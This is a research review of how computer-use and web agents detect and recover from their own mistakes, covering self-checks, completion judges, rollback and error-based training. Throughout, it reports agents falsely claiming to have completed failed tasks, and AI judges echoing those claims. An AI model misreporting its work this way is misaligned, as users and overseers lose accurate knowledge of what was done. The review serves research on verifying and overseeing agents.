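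Language models are less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user's message. In Tsui's tests, this blind spot, measured as the relative drop in the correction rate, averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that corrected 80 per cent of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 per cent of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since the examples used to train such models rarely show a writer correcting a mistake.

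A one-word prompt was enough to make the models use knowledge they already had, which is probably the best evidence in favour of telling an agent to check. But the errors were planted, and the models could recognise them. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. A false belief about a web page is a natural error, so the lower figures are probably the better guide, although these tests involved maths and factual questions, not screens.

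A web agent that checks the record of its run is reviewing its own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a fresh session review a model's work, so that the model treats it as someone else's. Results from robots suggest that this can help. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex controlled robots. Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1 per cent of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9 per cent. A fresh AI judge, which saw only the final images that the agents had already received, recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's. The evidence of failure was therefore usually in the agent's input. The judge's results cover only false claims, so they don't show how often it would have rejected a true one.

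*RUIBench* also tested automatic retries. The share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success fell from 87.5 per cent to 81.2 when the software reported failed actions to the agent, and to 75.0 with automatic retries. Neither drop is convincing, because 14, 13 and 12 runs out of 16 would give these percentages. The retries didn't improve task success. They can repair an action that didn't go through, but they don't help when a robot carries out every action properly and puts the wrong object in the box.

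### Agents that already check

Programming agents that work through a command line can run tests, which gives them an advantage over agents on websites. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten of these programming agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point and graded the solution. They compared this grade with the results of the agent's own checks.

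The agents already checked their work in 99.5 per cent of runs, so an instruction to check would have changed almost nothing. They detected 61.4 per cent of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4 per cent of those they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7 per cent of the time, but solutions that passed a check were right only 51.5 per cent of the time. Self-checking was still useful, as accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

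Screen agents seem to check less. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that work through a plausible series of menus and dialogs, then declare success without looking for the exported file or confirming that the change was saved. In *VLAA-GUI*, Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) required their desktop agent to check. It first lists what the screen should show once the task is complete, then compares the screen with this list at every step. When it tries to stop, a separate call to the same model examines the evidence and can prevent it from stopping.

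In one run, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The judge refused its first attempt to stop because the number was still grey. The agent looked up instructions, found a second slide template it had missed, and tried to stop again. The judge refused again because the file was unsaved, so the agent saved it.

The overall gains were less impressive. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without the completion check.

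| Model and benchmark | Step limit | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 51.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 51.3 | 61.0 |

The check helped a lot on Windows and slightly on most of the OSWorld tests. With Gemini and a 50-step limit, it seems to have hurt performance, perhaps because checking used up steps. It also prevented few false claims of completion. On the 361 OSWorld tasks with a 100-step limit, the number of false claims fell from 105 to 91 for Sonnet and from 102 to 100 for Gemini. Even with the check, Sonnet ended 92 per cent of its failed tasks by claiming to have completed them, and Gemini 86 per cent.

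Han and colleagues also added a rule that an agent must switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut, if it repeats an action twice with no visible effect. Without this rule, repetitive loops appeared in 12 per cent of Sonnet's failed tasks and 21 per cent of Gemini's. False claims of completion were several times as common. The rule does not address these, because an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded moves on instead of repeating the action.

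### Deciding beforehand what success looks like

A separate checker doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked 14 versions of multimodal models to judge runs by web and desktop agents. The models recognised only 34 to 78 per cent of the failures. They tended to approve flawed runs, which the paper calls *agreement bias*, and often wrote reasoning to justify the verdict. This happened even though the checkers saw screenshots and actions without the agent's commentary, and even when the checker and the agent came from different companies.

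The checker did better when it described what an agent ought to do before seeing the run. It based this description on the task and the opening screenshot, then judged the run against it. For example, if an agent is asked to buy the cheapest item of some kind and puts the first search result in the basket, a checker might approve the run. The omission is easier to notice if the checker has already written that the agent should sort by price. With this extra step, the models recognised 51 to 87 per cent of the failures.

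The difference also appeared in live runs, where the checker's feedback could make the agent go back. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on copied websites, an agent completed 45 per cent of the tasks alone, 46 per cent with an ordinary checker and 54 per cent with one that stated its expectations first. For another agent on OSWorld, the figures were 22, 24 and 27 per cent.

Another remedy is to give the checking model better evidence from the screen. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives it screenshots from before and after the action, a filtered description of what changed, and the action's purpose. This should make it easy to spot a click that had no effect, but not a mistaken click on Larkstay's advertisement, which also changes the page. To catch that click, the model needs a more specific expectation than "a booking form opens", such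 as "the form is at Larkstay's address and names the Hotel Miramar".

### Writing the belief down

Some prompts do improve an agent's beliefs without an outside checker. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), teams of three GPT-4 agents searched five rooms for bombs in a text game. When each agent kept a written record of its beliefs about the rooms, bombs and tools, and updated it after every observation, invalid actions fell from 28.2 to 13.9 per cent of the total, and teams finished in an average of 12.3 rounds instead of 28.3.

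Invalid actions are those that break the game's rules, such as moving to a room that isn't adjacent, so they measure false beliefs only indirectly. The agents' accuracy in answering questions about what they knew is a more direct measure, and it rose from 80.0 to 97.2 per cent. But these agents remembered only the last two rounds of the game, so part of the benefit probably came from having notes at all. The game also gave clear feedback when an action was impossible, which a website often doesn't. Each version had only three trials.

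*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tested more precisely what an agent should write, again in text-only environments. The usual method, ReAct, has the agent reason about its next action. *ReflAct* instead told the agent to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal, and changed the worked example in the prompt to match. On a set of simulated household tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 85.1 to 93.3 per cent and a small Llama model's from 29.1 to 60.5 per cent. In one run, an agent tried to cool a lettuce with the fridge from across the room. The environment replied "Nothing happens", and the agent worked out that it had to go to the fridge first.

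Agents using the same Llama model did worse when they only stated the current state than when they used ordinary ReAct. Kim and colleagues also found that writing a thought made the model much more certain of its next action, and that a wrong thought pushed it towards a wrong action. Writing down a belief can therefore entrench a mistake as well as expose one. Reasoning also had mixed effects in AndroidFlux.

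An agent on the rival's site that is told to "state which page you are on" might add "I am on Larkstay's booking form" to the record. Asking the agent to copy out the web address before it types anything seems more promising, because the address is evidence rather than the agent's own conclusion. This works only if the software supplies the address and the agent compares it with Larkstay's.

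## Training agents to notice errors, and checking them from outside

Beyond prompting, developers can train the model to predict what each action should do, train it on mistakes, or add software that can send the agent back or overrule it. Researchers have tested these methods on quite different errors, and few of the tests include a wrong page that looks right.

### Predicting the next screen

In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a phone agent called VeriGUI to predict the effect of each action and compare that prediction with the next screen. At each step, VeriGUI writes its reasoning, a verdict on its previous action, its next action, and what the screen should show afterwards. The verdict can only be "success" or "no change", so VeriGUI has no separate label for a screen that changed in the wrong way.

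In the first of two training stages, the model imitates examples, 70 per cent of which are ordinary successful steps. The rest pair the screen from before an action with a history in which the action has already happened. From these, the model learns to answer "no change", work out what went wrong and try again.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on the same kinds of examples. The reward for a step is

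*R* = *R*(action) + 0.5 · *R*(prediction) + 0.5 · *R*(verdict)

The first term is 1 for the right action and −1 for a wrong one. The second measures how closely the agent's prediction resembles one written by GPT-4o, and is zero if the action is wrong. The third is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for reporting a failure after a success, and −2 for reporting a success after a failure.

The uneven penalties discourage hallucinated progress. If the agent thinks its action worked with probability *p*, the third term gives an average reward of 3*p* − 2 for answering "success" and 1 − 1.5*p* for "no change". "Success" is therefore the better answer only when *p* is above two-thirds.

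To test recovery, Zhang and colleagues again paired unchanged screens with histories that listed an action as done. The original 3-billion-parameter model chose a correct recovery action in 35.0 per cent of cases. Training on successful steps alone lowered this to 29.7 per cent, adding the failures raised it to 45.5, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.1. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 34.1 to 52.5 per cent.

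This test assumes that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this excludes unintended navigation, partly completed changes and crashes. The assumption fits misclicks poorly, since most of the wrong clicks in *ConClick* hit another interface element. On Larkstay, VeriGUI's training would have covered the click in the margin but not the click on the advertisement.

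VeriGUI also did better on live tasks, where an agent can reach a wrong page. On AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter version completed 25.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.9 per cent for the original model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it had learnt a general habit of checking itself. But it had also trained on a large set of recorded phone tasks, and the live tests didn't include a model trained on the same recordings without the failures, so some or all of the gain could come from being better at using a phone.

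### Making mistakes out of correct runs

*GUI-Reflection* includes wrong pages in its training examples. It starts with recordings in which every step is right, then has a multimodal model rewrite the user's goal so that one step becomes a plausible mistake. For example, if the goal changes from booking a flight to booking a hotel, a tap on "Flights" becomes an error. The recording already contains the screenshot that followed the tap, so nobody has to fake a wrong page.

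In the new example, the agent recognises the mistake and either presses "back" or continues correctly from where it is. If it presses "back", the researchers add another example, in which they assume the earlier screen has returned and the agent chooses the right action. They also created simpler mistakes by inserting a useless action into a correct run, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page.

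Before this, the model practised judging from two screenshots whether an action had achieved a stated purpose. The original model, InternVL2.5-8B, recognised 51.1 per cent of failed actions. Ordinary training on screens lowered this to 21.6 per cent, but training that included the extra exercises raised it to 93.5 per cent. That last figure is probably a little too high, because the test questions came from the same two collections of recordings as the training questions.

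In the last stage, the agent attempted tasks on simulated phones and learnt from its own mistakes. When a run failed, a multimodal model found the first wrong step and wrote down the correct action, along with what an agent that had noticed the mistake would do next. On the harder tasks, the success rate was 14.6 per cent without any reflection examples, 23.6 per cent with the artificial mistakes, and 34.7 per cent when the agent also learnt from its own. The last increase can't be attributed entirely to better error detection, because these corrections also taught the agent how to avoid the mistake.

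One run comes close to the Larkstay problem. The agent had to use Simple Calendar Pro but opened Google Calendar. It wrote that it was in the wrong app, went back and chose the other calendar icon. The researchers picked this run as an illustration and don't report how often the agent caught such mistakes.

### Learning from mistakes that agents really make

Bu and colleagues argue that artificial mistakes are too easy to spot. They had annotators mark when the error in each of 300 failed runs first became recognisable. Many of these errors could be recognised only after several steps, while most errors in existing training sets, including the one from *GUI-Reflection*, were recognisable at once.

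The GUI-RobustEval test uses mistakes made by 12 desktop agents. Experts located the action that caused each failure and sorted the failures into 11 types. In each of the test's 1,216 cases, another agent takes over up to five steps after the mistake. The test records whether the new agent's first thought shows that it has noticed the error, and whether it completes the task.

When GPT-5.1 took over a task five steps late, it detected 33.9 per cent of the errors and completed 11.2 per cent of the tasks. With a separate model, Jedi-7B, locating its clicks, it detected almost the same share of errors (34.6 per cent) but completed 29.1 per cent of the tasks. Better clicking therefore greatly improved recovery.

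Recovery also varied with the type of mistake. Five leading agents recovered from 43.1 per cent of the cases involving a wrong button or menu item, but only 12.7 per cent of those involving a wrong target, such as the wrong file or slide. When an agent has the wrong target, as with the rival's booking form, each later action can work perfectly and still be useless.

To produce training data, Bu and colleagues built a system called RoTS, which works on computers that it can reset:

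1. An agent attempts a task four times, and an AI judge separates the successes from the failures.
2. In a successful run, RoTS looks for a step where the agent's proposed next actions are often wrong, and restarts from there to collect new mistakes.
3. In a failed run, a model locates the error with the help of neighbouring attempts and writes advice. An agent then tries to recover from the erroneous state using that advice.
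4. After 32 rounds, other models filter out incorrect steps. The rest become training examples, including correct steps from failed runs.

The full training set had 800,000 steps, a tenth of which involved reflection. The larger model trained on it, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4 per cent of OSWorld tasks, compared with 34.1 per cent for OpenCUA-32B, a similar-sized agent trained on human demonstrations. The two agents differ in more than their error data, so a smaller experiment is better evidence of the effect of that data. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four mixtures of 100,000 steps. All results are percentages.

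| Ordinary steps | Steps with reflection | Errors noticed | Tasks completed after an error | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from people | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| 90,000 from people | 10,000 on people's mistakes | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 90,000 from people | 10,000 on agents' mistakes | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| 90,000 from agents | 10,000 on agents' mistakes | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

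The model clearly learned more from agents' mistakes than from people's. But the experiment didn't compare real errors with artificial ones, because people's mistakes are also real. None of these studies compared training the same model on RoTS data with training it on the altered recordings from *GUI-Reflection*. I suspect agents' own errors are better for training, since they include ones that surface late, but how much better is unknown.

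The results on GUI-RobustEval may also favour RoTS, because some of the test errors came from agents, including OpenCUA-7B, that had helped produce RoTS's training data. The gain on OSWorld is smaller, but this objection applies less to it.

Too much reflection in training can also lower scores. OSWorld scores were highest when a tenth of the training steps involved reflection. When 30 per cent did, the score fell from 21.4 to 14.8 per cent, which was worse than with no reflection. DigiRL learnt to go back after mistakes without written reflections.

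### Letting the software go back

Even after training, an agent must navigate back from a wrong page on its own. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives that job to the surrounding software, which stores the web address at every step. After each action, the agent's model gets a separate prompt to judge the new page and decide whether to continue. If not, it gets another prompt listing the earlier pages and chooses which one to return to. The software then opens that page's address and deletes the later steps from the agent's record.

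Deleting those steps removes any mistaken notes the agent made, such as "I am on Larkstay's booking form". This is safe only if the return works. In ReTRACE, software cut an agent's history after a failed repair, and the agent then acted as though a closed menu were still open.

Zhang and colleagues tested a rollback system for text-based agents on live websites, with GPT-4o grading the runs. With Llama 3.3 70B, rollback raised complete success from 38.1 to 44.3 per cent on one benchmark and from 20.9 to 24.1 per cent on another. The gains with Qwen2.5-72B were between two and three points, and one of them was smaller than the variation between runs. Agents had to struggle out of an erroneous state in 19 per cent of runs without rollback and 7 per cent with it.

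The same model chooses the action and judges the result, so it can misread the page both times. The paper doesn't report how many wrong pages the judging step caught or missed.

Being able to go back may not help an agent that doesn't know when to do it. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave untrained agents a command that restored an earlier state in games and text-based worlds. The command made little difference and sometimes lowered success slightly. A model trained to use it improved from 58.8 to 63.5 per cent on Minesweeper. When that model could make up to three attempts, carrying forward lessons from the abandoned ones, it reached 95.3 per cent. The study didn't include web pages, and most websites can't restore their state as completely as a game can.

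Going back in a browser only reloads an earlier page. It does not remove an order from the company's computers or a sent message from someone else's inbox. To reverse an order, the agent has to take a new action, such as cancelling it, which the company may not allow. Going back does not undo smaller changes either, such as adding an item to a basket. A check is therefore most useful just before the agent submits something.

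### A second model that can refuse "done"

A second model can also check an agent's claim to have finished, as the completion check in *VLAA-GUI* does. If the model rejects the claim, the run continues.

An outside check is only as reliable as the judge that makes it. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 AI judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge reached 70 per cent precision, so more than 30 per cent of the runs each one approved had failed. The benchmarks' automatic rules reached 83.8 per cent precision but approved only 55.9 per cent of the successful runs. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

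Judges that read the agent's reasoning sometimes accepted its false claims. In one run, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that this was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshots, agreed that the agent had "successfully reached the correct product page". In another run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

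Adding a screenshot improved a judge's precision only slightly. When Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge only the agent's account and actions, its precision was 60.7 per cent. Precision was 64.5 per cent with the final screenshot added, and 62.1 per cent with both the screenshot and the page's text.

Hiding the agent's account from the judge doesn't solve the problem either, because Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when the judge didn't see that account. In their tests, asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote barely helped. On failed runs in one benchmark, a single answer was right only 48 per cent of the time, so the majority could easily be wrong.

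These judges used older models, and some newer results are better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a judge that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a judge agreed closely with human annotators on 518 intermediate goals. Its false approvals came from runs where the history suggested success but another window hid the program's real state. It also rejected some goals that the agent had achieved, because the evidence was no longer on the screen.

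### Screens, addresses and stored data

A judge can avoid some of these mistakes by looking for its own evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that runs after the agent has stopped. It first explores the app and its files, then turns the user's request into a list of requirements. For each requirement, it chooses what to inspect, such as the screen, a file or a database.

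The software labels every piece of evidence by its source. The checker can use the agent's statement that it saved a note to decide where to look, but not by itself as proof that the note exists. In live tests, the checker needs one confirmation from stored data to accept a requirement and two separate pieces of contrary evidence to reject it. If it can't decide, it abstains.

Sun and colleagues compared this checker with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a model-written program that inspected stored data. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The figures in the table are percentages, and abstentions count as refusals.

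| Tasks | Checker | Failed runs approved | Successful runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Final screenshot | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9 | 84.8 |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7 | 87.9 |
| OSWorld | Final screenshot | 27.9 | 75.0 |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9 | 78.1 |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9 | 71.3 |
| ScienceBoard | Final screenshot | 24.8 | 60.0 |
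| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7 | 72.5 |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4 | 60.0 |

Even with access to stored data, the generated programs approved almost as many failed runs as the screenshot judge did, and slightly more on AndroidWorld. They could check the wrong place, because the model wrote them without first exploring the app. In a separate audit of 160 runs, *SCALECUA* (2026) found that similar programs agreed with human experts 82.5 per cent of the time. VeriCUA was better at rejecting failed runs, and caught about 80 per cent of agents' false claims of completion.

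When Sun and colleagues restricted VeriCUA to the screen on AndroidWorld, it approved only 3 of 41 failed runs, the same number as with stored data. But it reached a verdict in only 45 per cent of runs, compared with 82 per cent with stored data. In that test, stored data mainly helped by settling cases the screen left open. Stored data can also expose errors that a screenshot doesn't show. *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that a run can look approximately correct in a screenshot even though the program's exact state is wrong.

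A page's text can show that it is the wrong page even when it looks right. One recorded run ended on a screen of cheap shoes. VeriCUA found from the text that the agent was on a page of keyword search results instead of the shop's category page, and that some prices were above the user's limit.

The web address would be the simplest evidence that the booking form belongs to the rival. Ordinary software can compare it with Larkstay's before the agent submits anything, without asking a model what the page looks like. None of these studies tested an address check separately, so its benefit is unmeasured. The check would not catch an agent choosing the wrong hotel on Larkstay's site, or a confirmation for a booking that the site never saved. It could also stop a correct booking if Larkstay sends customers to another company's address to pay.

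A simple checker that uses a stronger model can do better than a more elaborate one. On 1,019 recorded runs, VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human labels 87.2 per cent of the time, while a judge that made a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 89.7 per cent of the time. On the hardest 284 of those runs, the two were almost equal. Using recordings puts VeriCUA at a disadvantage because it can't open a file or page that the recording left out.

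### What checking costs

VeriGUI's checks add fairly little overhead because one model does everything in a single reply. The 7-billion-parameter version took 2.40 seconds per step, compared with 1.29 for the original model, but time per task rose only from 11.3 to 14.6 seconds. Separate judges usually add more overhead. In live use, the two-step judge from Andrade and colleagues raised total token use to 2.2 times that of the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for an ordinary judge.

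VeriCUA took about 97 seconds to check a phone task. On one set of recordings, it used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, while three simpler judges together used at most 35,000. Sun and colleagues consider it better suited to selecting training data than to interactive use. Accuracy also matters when selecting training data, because an agent trained on wrongly approved runs learns to copy them.

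False alarms are another drawback, and they add up if a judge checks every step. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 2 per cent of correct steps, independently each time. Over 50 steps, it would interrupt 64 per cent of flawless runs at least once. If it checked only twice, before the agent submitted a form and before it declared the task complete, it would interrupt about 4 per cent. With fewer checks, the agent may act on a false belief for longer, but the judge can still catch the error before the most harmful action.

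In the tests by Andrade and colleagues, the two-step judge wrongly objected in 7.4 per cent of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of them. Only 0.8 per cent of all tasks turned from success to failure, while 10 per cent improved. VeriCUA would hold up more correct work if developers used it as a strict gate. It refused or abstained on 12 per cent of successful runs on AndroidWorld and 40 per cent on ScienceBoard. Asking the user about unsettled cases would be less strict but would give the user more to do.

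Some claims have no reliable check. Sun and colleagues had full access to a simulated phone's files and databases, but a traveller's agent can't search Larkstay's booking records. After submitting the form, the agent could open the "My bookings" page in a new session and look for the room. This would reveal a booking made on the rival's site, if the traveller has an account and Larkstay updates the page promptly. Before the agent submits the form, there is no booking to look up, so it has to rely on the page and its address.
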